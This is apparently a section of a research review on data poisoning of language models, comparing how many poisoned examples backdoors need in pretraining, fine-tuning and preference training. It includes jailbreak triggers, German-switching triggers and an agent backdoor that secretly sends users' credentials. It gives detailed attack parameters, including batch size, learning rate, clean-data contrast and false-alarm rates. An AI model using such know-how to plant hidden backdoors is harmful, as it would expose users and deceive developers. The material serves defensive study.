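The number of poisoned examples in these fine-tuning experiments ranges from 15 or fewer, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 750 or more, for the tool-using agent. The jailbreak backdoor on Llama took about 30. The attack on T5 used 100 wrongly labelled examples, but the model saw each one ten times. Some attacks failed at similar counts. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested through OpenAI's service did not learn the flawed-code backdoor even with as many as 100 poisoned examples and five passes, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

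The 30 or so examples in the Llama attack are about an eighth of the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor in pretraining. The true difference could be smaller, since fewer than 250 documents might have been enough. The two attacks also have different goals, and a jailbreak may be unusually easy to achieve through fine-tuning. Llama probably learned how to answer many harmful questions in pretraining, so the poison only has to suppress the refusals that later training added. The models in the gibberish experiment started with no knowledge and had to learn their backdoor alongside ordinary language.

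The attack on the tool-using agent also took place during fine-tuning, but it needed at least three times as many poisoned examples as the gibberish attack needed documents. Within fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies at least 50-fold between behaviours and models, far more than the eightfold gap between the Llama jailbreak and the pretraining result. The eightfold gap can't be attributed to the training stage without testing the same behaviour in both stages.

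## One goal tested in both pretraining and fine-tuning: switching language

The closest published comparison is a pair of experiments in which Souly and colleagues used poisoned data to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack took 50 to 90 poisoned examples when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo. It took about 4,100 in the simplest test when they resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. However, the pretraining attack took fewer training updates on poisoned data, so the experiments do not show that either stage is easier to attack.

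### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo

The clean data consisted of questions with brief English answers, drawn from a pool of 125,000. To poison a pair, the team added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the translations itself, so the German would resemble the model's normal output. The team built sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, scattered the poisoned pairs randomly through each set, and trained on each pair once.

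At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the data, 50 examples in the smallest set would have become 5,000 in the largest. Even if dataset size caused the whole spread from 50 to 90, a hundredfold increase in data would have raised the number needed only 1.8-fold.

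The spread may also be due to chance. The team ran two or three trials for each setting near the threshold, but only one for most settings with 100,000 examples because those runs cost more.

### Resuming the pretraining of Pythia

Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, along with everything needed to restart the run. Souly and colleagues could therefore insert poison partway through the original pretraining and keep its batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter update. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a poisoned sequence, the trigger came at a random point and the next 300 tokens were in German.

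In one set of runs, every sequence in the inserted batches was poisoned. The team started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in the full run. From each of them, the ASR was high after four poisoned batches, or

4 × 1,024 = 4,096 poisoned sequences.

The model had trained on about 73 billion tokens at the first checkpoint and about 298 billion at the last. Four times as much earlier training did not make it harder to poison. This is a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning experiment, because all the clean text came before the poison instead of being mixed with it.

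Other runs, all started from the middle checkpoint, mixed poisoned and clean sequences. The team set the poison density, the share of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch, to 10%, 25% or 50%, and used a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Putting clean batches between the poisoned ones made little difference to how many poisoned sequences the attack needed.

The denser the poisoned batches, the more poisoned sequences the attack needed, although it finished in slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues published these results as curves, without a threshold count for each density, but the trend is clear enough to show that 4,096 is too high for poison mixed with clean text. A batch at 10% density holds about 102 poisoned sequences, so if the attack had needed eight such batches instead of four fully poisoned ones, it would have used about 820 poisoned sequences.

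A longer set of mixed runs lasted 300 steps, with overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned sequences had similar ASRs, whatever the rate. This supports the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the 0.1% runs can confirm it only up to about 307 poisoned sequences, which is all they contain. The 5% runs contain about 15,400.

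In both experiments, the models kept writing English when the trigger was absent. But the Pythia models trained on fully poisoned batches sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Models trained on mixed batches mostly avoided this mistake, probably because the clean sequences showed them when not to switch. Poisoning also had little effect on Pythia's accuracy on eight benchmarks, which changed by at most one percentage point after five fully poisoned batches and 995 clean ones.

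### Counting updates instead of examples

The fine-tuning runs used a batch size of 1, so each poisoned example produced its own gradient step, while Pythia's four fully poisoned batches produced four gradient steps in total.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | Pythia-6.9B, fully poisoned batches |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per batch | 1 | 1,024 |
| Success measure | ASR above 80% | High ASR |
| Poisoned examples needed | 50 to 90 | About 4,100 |
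| Updates on poisoned data | 50 to 90 | About 4 |
| Arrangement of poison | Scattered among clean examples | Consecutive batches |

Installing the language switch took about 45 to 80 times as many poisoned examples in pretraining as in fine-tuning, but between 1/22 and 1/12 as many updates.

An attacker who posts pages on the web has to supply the examples but can't control the training updates, so the number of examples is a more practical measure than the number of updates. But such an attacker is very unlikely to fill a whole pretraining batch. Poisoned pages scattered through a corpus would mostly land in separate batches, as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment probably did. The Pythia figure of 4,096 comes from concentrating poisoned examples in the same batches, which takes more of them than spreading them out.

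### Why a full batch wastes poison

For each example in a batch, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to shift the parameters so that the model predicts that example better. It then averages the gradients. If a share d of the batch is poisoned, the average is

g = d × g(poison) + (1 − d) × g(clean).

Suppose the parameters always moved in proportion to g, and each step added the same amount to what the model had learned. At a density of 10%, each step would push the model towards German a tenth as hard as in a fully poisoned batch. The attack would need ten times as many steps, so it would use the same number of poisoned sequences at either density.

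In the Pythia runs, how the poisoned examples were spread over batches did matter, and Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential steps on poisoned data. All 1,024 gradients in a batch are calculated from the same parameters, so none of them reflects what the model learns from the others. A thousand similar examples in one batch therefore mostly repeat the same correction. If they are spread over many batches, training can calculate new gradients after each update and correct what the model has still not learned. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, may add to the benefit of spreading them out. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so a gradient ten times smaller can produce an update that is less than ten times smaller.

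The team left this hypothesis for further work, but the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the attack needed 50 or more poisoned steps on GPT-3.5-turbo and four on Pythia. A poisoned step in Pythia's training averaged over 1,024 different texts that all switched to German, which should give a much more reliable update direction than a single answer to a single question.

The Llama jailbreak results also fit a count of poisoned examples better than a count of the updates that contained them. The runs used batches of 32, so a set of 1,000 examples gave only about 31 updates. Thirty poisoned examples scattered at random would fall into about 19 of them. In the set of 100,000, nearly every poisoned example would have been in a separate batch, giving about 34 poisoned updates. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples in both cases. This agrees with Souly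 and colleagues' view that density matters only when a batch holds many poisoned examples, which they do not expect in realistic attacks.

### Batch size in other experiments

If the learning rate stays the same, a larger batch should also make each poisoned example less effective, because each update averages over more examples. A poisoned example determines the whole update in a batch of one but supplies less than a thousandth of the average in a batch of 1,024.

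*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a large effect of this kind in models that write short descriptions of code. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the average ASR fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at a batch size of 32. At that poisoning rate, a batch of 32 rarely contains more than one poisoned example, so each pass through the data had about the same number of poisoned updates at both batch sizes. The main difference was that each poisoned update in the larger batches also included 31 clean examples.

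Part of the drop may be due to weaker training, because larger batches mean fewer updates per pass over the data. The models' ordinary summaries also got worse. At a batch size of 32, one model's score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell to 2.7, while two others stayed above 17. A model that has barely learned to summarise code may not have had enough training to learn a backdoor either.

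Clarke and colleagues found that smaller batches had the opposite effect in their number-list experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B for ten passes on 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, and changed only the batch size.

| Batch size | Average poisoned examples per batch | Runs with any German answers | Peak rate of German answers, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 32 or 64 | 0.08 to 0.32 | None of nine | 0% |
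| 128 | 0.64 | One of three | 0% to 30% |
| 256 | 1.27 | All three | 2% to 24% |

With random mixing, about 4,800 updates would have included poison in the runs with batches of 16, compared with about 2,800 in the runs with batches of 256. Each poisoned example also made up a larger share of its update in the smaller batches. Either difference should have made the attack easier with batches of 16, yet it failed in all of those runs.

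The backdoor began to work at about one poisoned example per batch on average, but this threshold is not firm. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even when clean lists diluted the poison to an average of 0.48 poisoned lists per batch. The lists contained no German, so each one carried only a weak signal of the behaviour, and a larger batch may have helped by averaging out the noise. This result may not carry over to the two language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the poison contained German, but it does mean that "more steps on poison" is not a general rule.

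Clarke and colleagues also compared new examples with repeated ones. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones produced German answers to 84% of the prompts with the trigger. Ten passes over a tenth as much data, with almost the same number of updates, produced 72% and 77% in two sets of runs. Exposure was equal in the two designs although the poison count differed tenfold, so exposure predicted the results far better in this comparison. The GPT-3.5-turbo runs made a single pass. If repetition works as well for openly German examples, an attacker would need fewer of them when the developer trains for several passes.

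### Learning rate

The attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate, a multiplier of 16 in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 90 at the lowest, a multiplier of 1. Souly and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in the main experiment.

Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed 4.5-fold, roughly with the square root of the change. If only the total size of the updates mattered, the number would have risen 16-fold, from 20 to 320. A higher learning rate therefore makes each poisoned example more effective, but less than proportionally.

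Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. When the rate declined steadily during fine-tuning, poison scattered through the data worked about as well as it did at a constant rate. Poison placed at the end was much less effective because the training steps there were tiny. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore depend on when the poison appears in training, which an attacker who contributes to a shuffled dataset can't choose.

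Pythia was less sensitive to the learning rate. To compare the three checkpoints fairly, the team first trained them all at the low rate used near the end of pretraining. They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate, which was higher for earlier checkpoints. The attack took roughly the same number of batches, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier. But batches of 1,024 sequences are a coarse measure. A drop from four batches to three would be hard to see in noisy results, yet the attack would need over a thousand fewer poisoned sequences.

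OpenAI does not publish the learning rate to which the multiplier applies, so nobody outside the company can tell how the learning rates in the two experiments differed. Changing the multiplier had a 4.5-fold effect, much smaller than the 45-fold to 80-fold gap in the number of examples, but the team measured this only across the range of multipliers it tried.

### The remaining differences

The models and their training differ in ways that could each affect the count. GPT-3.5-turbo was already an assistant, and its size is not public. Pythia was a base model that had never learned to answer questions. Resumed pretraining adjusted all of Pythia's parameters, while OpenAI's service may have used LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters. The optimiser may also have differed. In the number-list experiments, a Gemma model that learned the backdoor with AdamW, a variant of Adam,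 never learned it with plain gradient descent.

The clean fine-tuning data was also much less diverse than typical pretraining data, as Souly and colleagues note. It consisted of brief factual answers, whereas Pythia's corpus mixes many kinds of text. A switch to German stands out among thousands of short English answers, so a model might learn it faster.

A poisoned example also differs between the two settings. In fine-tuning, the whole answer was in German, but in a poisoned Pythia sequence German took up about 300 of the 2,048 tokens, so a "fully poisoned" batch was about 15% German. The 4,096 sequences still held about 1.2 million German tokens, far more than 90 brief answers could contain. Counting tokens instead of examples would therefore increase fine-tuning's advantage, while counting updates gives the advantage to pretraining.

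A proper comparison would use one model throughout. Researchers could scatter single poisoned sequences through a stretch of Pythia's pretraining, then fine-tune a clean copy on poisoned sequences of the same length, with the same batch size and learning rate. Until someone does this, the gap between 50 and 4,096 reflects how the two experiments arranged their poison more than any difference between pretraining and fine-tuning.

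### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also fitted an equation to the results of each experiment, including the Llama jailbreak. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches many formulas for a simple one that fits. In the equations below, n is the number of examples in the dataset and b is the amount of poison. The last column shows each equation solved for an ASR of 80%.

| Experiment | Fitted equation | Poison needed for 80% ASR |
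|---|---|---|
| Llama, jailbreak | ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b) | 30 at n = 1,000; 34 at n = 100,000 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, German | ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b) | 32 at n = 1,000; 37 at n = 100,000 |
| Pythia, German | ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b) | 3.2 at any n |

The GPT-3.5-turbo equation works as follows. Without poison, b is 0, the exponent 0.9^b is 1, and the ASR is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each added poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent shrinks towards zero, the ASR climbs towards 100%. Taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen ASR:

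b = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)] ÷ ln(1/0.9).

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the size of the dataset only through a double logarithm, so it grows extremely slowly. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, 35 in a set of 10,000, 37 in a set of 100,000, and 39 in a set of about 2.2 million, the size of the one for Olmo 3 Instruct.

These figures are well below the 50 to 90 examples that the runs needed. With 50 poisoned examples, the equation predicts an ASR of about 95% to 97%. Rounding could explain the mismatch, because the published equation gives the base as 0.9, which could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95. Over that range, the predicted number of poisoned examples needed goes from 20 to 65 for a set of 1,000 and from 24 to 76 for a set of 100,000. The published equation can describe the shape of the curve, but the observed 50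 to 90 is the better estimate of how many are needed.

In the Pythia equation, b almost certainly counts poisoned batches, although the accompanying table defines it as the number of poisoned samples in every row. If b counted samples, the table's value of 3.2 would mean that about three poisoned sequences are enough to plant the backdoor. The experiment contradicts this, because a single fully poisoned batch already held 1,024. If b counts batches, the equation gives an ASR of 76% after three and 90% after four, which matches the reported result. On this reading, 3.2 batches equal about 3,300 sequences, and comparing the 3.2 directly with the 32 for GPT-3.5-turbo would wrongly suggest that pretraining needs a tenth as many examples.

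There is little reason to trust the double logarithm as a law. It comes from the starting value of 2/n, which implies that an unpoisoned model would switch to German on 0.2% of prompts after training on 1,000 examples and on 0.002% after 100,000. There is no obvious reason for the rate to fall this way, and checking it would take tens of thousands of test prompts. The predicted rise from 32 to 37 examples is also smaller than the usual gap of ten between the poison counts tested near the threshold.

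The formulas may include n because of how the team chose them. They looked for the simplest equation that included the ASR, the amount of poison and the size of the dataset, so a formula without n would normally have been excluded, even if it fitted nearly as well. The Pythia equation is an exception and has no n. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas behave alike within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted mathematical operations can produce a different formula.

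The choice of formula matters little between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, where the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed in the runs, but it matters a great deal for larger datasets. For a dataset with as many items as Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 3.87 billion, the GPT-3.5-turbo equation gives 43 poisoned examples. A power law that rises from 50 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 to 90 at n = 100,000, which is also consistent with the observed range, gives about 350.

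## Experiments on small, task-specific fine-tuning sets

A handful of poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share of a small fine-tuning set, but sets for a single use vary widely in size. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six popular public sets for teaching models to reason step by step, ranging from 1,000 examples to 5.7 million. Ten poisoned examples would be 1% of the smallest set, and 750 would be three quarters of it. Experiments on sets of a few thousand examples or fewer have produced both counts.

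### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the combined set. They wanted each model to mention a chosen thing, such as a year or a country, whenever a user asked for one kind of writing, and to behave normally otherwise. In the main test, that kind of writing was a poem based on a title. The attack counted as successful on a test prompt if the answer mentioned the chosen thing at least once.

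The team tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. They varied the kind of thing the model had to mention (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name), whether it had to use one fixed term or any member of the category, and whether each poisoned answer mentioned it once or five times. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 38.8%. The best version exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and 80%, the threshold that Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning, on seven. The highest ASR was 91.5%. The best results indicate what a well-informed attacker could achieve, while the average is a better guide to how well an attack with ten poisoned examples usually works.

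On other tasks, the models mentioned the chosen thing in about 0.5% of answers on average. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues describe the attack as having no trigger, since the prompts contain no special word. However, the targeted task itself worked much like a rare trigger, because none of the 1,000 clean examples belonged to it and the ten poisoned examples were the only fine-tuning data for it. A company whose data already included several hundred clean poems would probably be harder to attack with ten bad ones, but the experiment did not test this. The clean set also stayed at 1,000 examples throughout, so the results don't establish whether the number of poisoned examples or their 1% rate mattered.

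### What made ten examples more or less effective

The same ten-example budget gave very different results depending on the attack and the training method.

| Change | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Five mentions of a fixed term in each poisoned answer instead of one | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Answers of 1,000 words instead of 100 | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| A story based on given facts instead of a poem from a title | 38.8% | 12.3% |
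| Training the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| Adjusting all parameters instead of using LoRA | 43.1% | 4.7% |

The last two rows are averages over three models. Sun and colleagues suggest that both training changes dilute the poison by spreading the learning over more tokens or more parameters. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0001 with LoRA and 0.00001 when they adjusted all parameters. Attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama needed more poison at lower learning rates, so this tenfold difference could be a simpler explanation for much of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

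Longer answers weakened the attack partly because the chosen term made up less of the text. In a follow-up, the team kept the length at 1,000 words and changed only where the term appeared. This raised the attack success rate three- to fourfold, so length alone does not determine how hard a text is to poison.

The models sometimes learned a general rule from the ten examples. When any year counted as a success, the poisoned answers contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. The models did not generalise in this way with people's names. With five mentions per answer, the attack success rate was 50.4% for one fixed name and 12.7% for any name from a list.

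Model size made no significant difference across 864 combinations of model, task and attack. More poisoned examples generally made attacks more successful. Ten were far from enough on the story task, where one model's attack success rate averaged about 7% over eight versions of the attack. Doubling the count to 20 raised the average to about 14%, although one version became less successful.

*PoisonForge* trained its models for six passes over the data, so ten poisoned examples produced 60 exposures. Sun and colleagues chose six passes to let the poison take full effect, and reported results only after the sixth. Wan and colleagues' attack on T5 was far weaker after two passes than after ten, so ten poisoned examples might do very little in a single pass.

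### Fifty one-word answers

*The 'Sure' Trap* reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples with only one pass over the training data. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with a one-word answer of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. The set also included an equal number of harmful requests with refusals, and the rest was ordinary instructions.

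Two Llama models learned to agree almost every time once the fine-tuning set contained 20 to 50 poisoned examples. With more than 50, they also answered 60% to 80% of the harmful requests containing the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same in sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, even though 50 examples are 5% of the smaller set and 0.5% of the larger one.

GPT-3.5-turbo crossed the same threshold and gave the one-word agreement nearly every time, but it stopped there and produced nothing harmful, even when the set contained several hundred poisoned examples. Fifty is therefore the number of poisoned examples needed to teach a one-word reply, which leads to harmful answers only in some models.

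The attack needed more poisoned examples when the training examples were less like the test. After the team removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the one-word answer became reliable at about 150 examples. The smaller Llama then answered only about 20% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 5% of those without it.

Souly and colleagues needed about 30 examples, each with a full harmful answer, to bring Llama to an attack success rate of 80%. Leaving out the harmful answers seems to have raised the number needed only modestly, although the two studies used different data and thresholds.

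### A hidden tool call that needed at least 750

The attack in *SilentCall* needed far more examples than either of these, and three times as many as the 250 documents used in the pretraining attack that produced gibberish. The target is an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in the agent's instructions reaches 2026, the attack is meant to make it add a command that sends the user's passwords and keys to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply.

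The team made each poisoned example from an ordinary conversation by changing the year and inserting the extra command. They trained Qwen3-4B for two passes on clean examples mixed with 25 to 3,181 poisoned ones. Across the 161 runs, the backdoor never reached the required attack success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. With the smallest clean set, of 795 examples, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the total.

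*SilentCall* also groups the runs by poisoning rate.

| Poisoned share of examples | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15% to 25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25% to 35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35% to 45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45% to 55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55% to 65% | 20 | 17 |
| Above 65% | 4 | 4 |

The team argues that the poisoning rate can't explain the results, because attacks succeeded less often when 35% to 45% of the data was poisoned than when 25% to 35% was. This is weak evidence, since success dropped only from 46% to 35%, which could easily be chance with 17 runs in the higher group, and the overall trend is upwards. The minimum number of poisoned examples needed is a better argument, because some runs succeeded with less than 25% poison, while with the smallest clean set no run succeeded until nearly half the data was poisoned.

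Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples but was never guaranteed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. A developer could not have told these runs apart by their final training losses, which were almost identical. An attacker with only one attempt would want considerably more than 1,000 poisoned examples.

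Using enough poisoned examples for the attack to succeed did not by itself make the attack selective. The next table shows how often the models in the 63 successful runs sent the credentials when the date was before 2026.

| Clean examples | Successful runs | Runs with at most 2% false alarms | Median false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
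| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, a typical successful model misbehaved on nearly every request, which any user who monitored its commands would notice. A hidden version of this attack needs about 1,000 poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones, so a set of 1,000 is too small for it. *SilentCall* assumes that the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so chooses all of its fine-tuning data. An attacker who could only contribute data would have to supply a large part of the victim's set.

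The planted behaviour probably explains much of the high count. A jailbreak lets a model use knowledge it already has, whereas this agent had to learn an exact new command and issue it alongside the correct one. The trigger may also have been hard to learn, because every conversation contained a date and only the year distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. Bowen and colleagues similarly found that 100 examples were too few for most of the GPT models they tested to learn a flawed-code backdoor tied to a year. *SilentCall* used one command and one trigger throughout, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

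### Poison that works only with clean data

In the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 clean lists raised the rate of German answers to 72%. The team calls this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

More clean data also meant longer training, which alone might have caused the rise. To test this, the team trained on just the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 updates, as many as in the largest mixture, and the model still gave no German answers. They did not repeat this test for smaller mixtures, but another experiment kept the total at 30,000 lists so that every run was equally long. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with 100% poison. Replacing 21,000 of the 30,000 poisoned lists with clean ones therefore made the attack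 work. In a second set of runs, the rate rose and fell in the same way but was lower at 30% poison, at 36.7%.

The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, the model gave no German answers after training on 400 poisoned lists, but answered 18% of triggered prompts in German after training on 500. Some repeat runs with 500 poisoned lists and the same settings produced no German. At such low counts, more clean data could also weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, the peak rate of German answers was 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.

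Adding clean data can greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. Gemma-3-4b-it eventually learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone, but its peak rate averaged only 26% with 50,000 lists and 76% with 100,000. A mixture of 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean lists reached 92%, though in a single run.

### Bird names, gamed tests and handwritten digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with poison that was more visible than the number lists. Training on 600 examples with obsolete bird names led Qwen3-8B to write as if in the 19th century in about 8% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. Both rates are probably too high, because an AI judge scored the answers leniently. When the team checked 220 answers that the judge had accepted in related runs, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century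 voice.

The Gemma runs with 100 and with 600 poisoned examples had the same number of updates, but the old-fashioned voice was common only with 600, so longer training alone did not explain the rise. The clean data also had to resemble the poison for the voice to be common. When the clean data contained general instructions instead of bird names, almost no answers showed the voice.

One experiment used 970 examples, which is closer to the size of a small company's dataset. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of minor tasks, with a special system prompt as the trigger. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful under that prompt. When only a fifth of them (194) were poisoned, the figure was 15.7%, even though all runs were equally long. The effect was still modest, since the model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the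 time before fine-tuning.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, the effect of adding clean images depended on which digits they showed. The team placed a white patch on 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The classifier labelled 9.8% of these as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

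The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean images. The model needed contrast only to extend the behaviour to inputs unlike the poisoned ones. This helps reconcile homeopathic learning with the jailbreak experiments, which tested models on the same kind of request they were trained on.

The effect also disappeared when the poisoned examples showed the harmful behaviour openly. With no clean data, 200 examples of risky financial advice were enough to make at least 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers harmful when the trigger was present. The trigger was an instruction to be malicious, which may have made the behaviour easier to learn.

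### A formula for the role of contrast

Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model to express their explanation that clean data supplies a contrast. Let x be the share of the odd behaviour that the model attributes to the task, L the share it attributes to the trigger, and r the share it leaves unexplained, so that x + L + r = 1. Ordinary conversation contains the trigger but not the task, so only L matters there.

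Training chooses the shares that minimise

n_p × r² + (a + q × n_c) × x² + c × L².

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to change, and act like extra examples in which the task alone, or the trigger alone, does not produce the behaviour. The formula assumes that c is much larger than a, because a name is a weaker signal than a whole task and linking the behaviour to it requires a bigger change.

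At the minimum, n_p × r, (a + q × n_c) × x and c × L are all equal. Writing r and x in terms of L and adding up the three shares gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. For 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the formula gives

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03.

The term of 30 comes from the missing contrast, so adding more poison barely raises L. With 100,000 clean lists of the same kind, that term falls to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76. L is then limited mainly by the 0.3 term, which only more poison can reduce. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

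| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L for q = 1 | German answers by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | At most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 650 | 100,000 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

The percentage of German answers should rise with L, but L does not predict the percentage itself, so the close match in some rows means little. The formula does explain why both poisoned and clean data are necessary. It does not predict the sudden failure between 500 and 400 poisoned lists, perhaps because it leaves out batches. For a fixed total and q = 1, it also predicts that the best mixture is half poison, whereas the experiments peaked at 30% to 35%. Its clearest failure is on Gemma, where the attack succeeded with poisoned lists alone, even though L cannot exceed a/(a + c),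 or 0.03, without clean data.

### Exposure, behaviour and the size of the set

Multiplying each count by the number of passes removes some of the differences between these attacks.

| Planted behaviour | Poison count | Passes | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a chosen thing in poems | 10 (amount tested) | 6 | 60 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 (threshold) | 1 | About 50 |
| Sending credentials through a hidden command | 750 (minimum) | 2 | 1,500 |
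| Writing in a 19th-century voice | 600 (amount tested) | 3 | 1,800 |
| Answering in German after training on number lists | About 500 (minimum) | 10 | About 5,000 |

Converting the counts to exposures removes the fivefold gap between 10 and 50 examples, although the two attacks had different goals and success measures. The conversion moves the other counts even further from these two, so exposure does not explain them. The hidden command was more complex than a one-word reply. The last two behaviours had to spread from bird names or number lists to ordinary conversation, which took hundreds of poisoned examples and many clean ones for contrast.

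None of these experiments shows that an attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the fine-tuning set is smaller. The one-word reply took about 50 in sets of 1,000 and 10,000, and the minimum for the hidden command was 750 with both the smallest and the largest clean sets. For the number lists, a small clean set made the attack harder. A small set may still help an attacker indirectly, because a developer with only 1,000 examples is more likely to train on them several times, and each pass exposes the model to the poisoned examples again without the attacker having to supply more.

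## Experiments on preference data

A poisoned example in instruction tuning contains the answer the attacker wants, and training makes that answer more likely. Poisoned preference data affects the model less directly, because each pair contains two answers and a label that only marks which one is better.

Researchers usually state the amount of poisoned preference data as a percentage of the dataset. *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in preference training, reports that earlier attacks succeeded with as little as 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The datasets described below contain between 42,537 and about 349,000 pairs, so 1% to 5% can mean anywhere from about 425 to about 17,450 poisoned pairs.

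### How a flipped label reaches the model

In the usual attack, the attacker adds a trigger to a prompt and swaps the labels, so that the more harmful answer counts as the better one. If the developer trains a reward model, it gives every answer a score r, and training lowers

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model's loss on a pair is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. With a lead of 2 points, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the labels turns the lead into a deficit of 2 points, which raises the loss to 2.13 and makes the pair's effect on the scores about seven times as strong. Thousands of clean pairs train the model toward the opposite ranking, but none of them contains the trigger, so the model can fit both kinds of pair by reversing its ranking only when the trigger is present.

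PPO then trains the assistant. The assistant writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The attacker's preferred answers play no part in this step. A backdoor can form only if some of the training prompts contain the trigger, the assistant sometimes answers them harmfully, and the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

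DPO skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs directly:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]).

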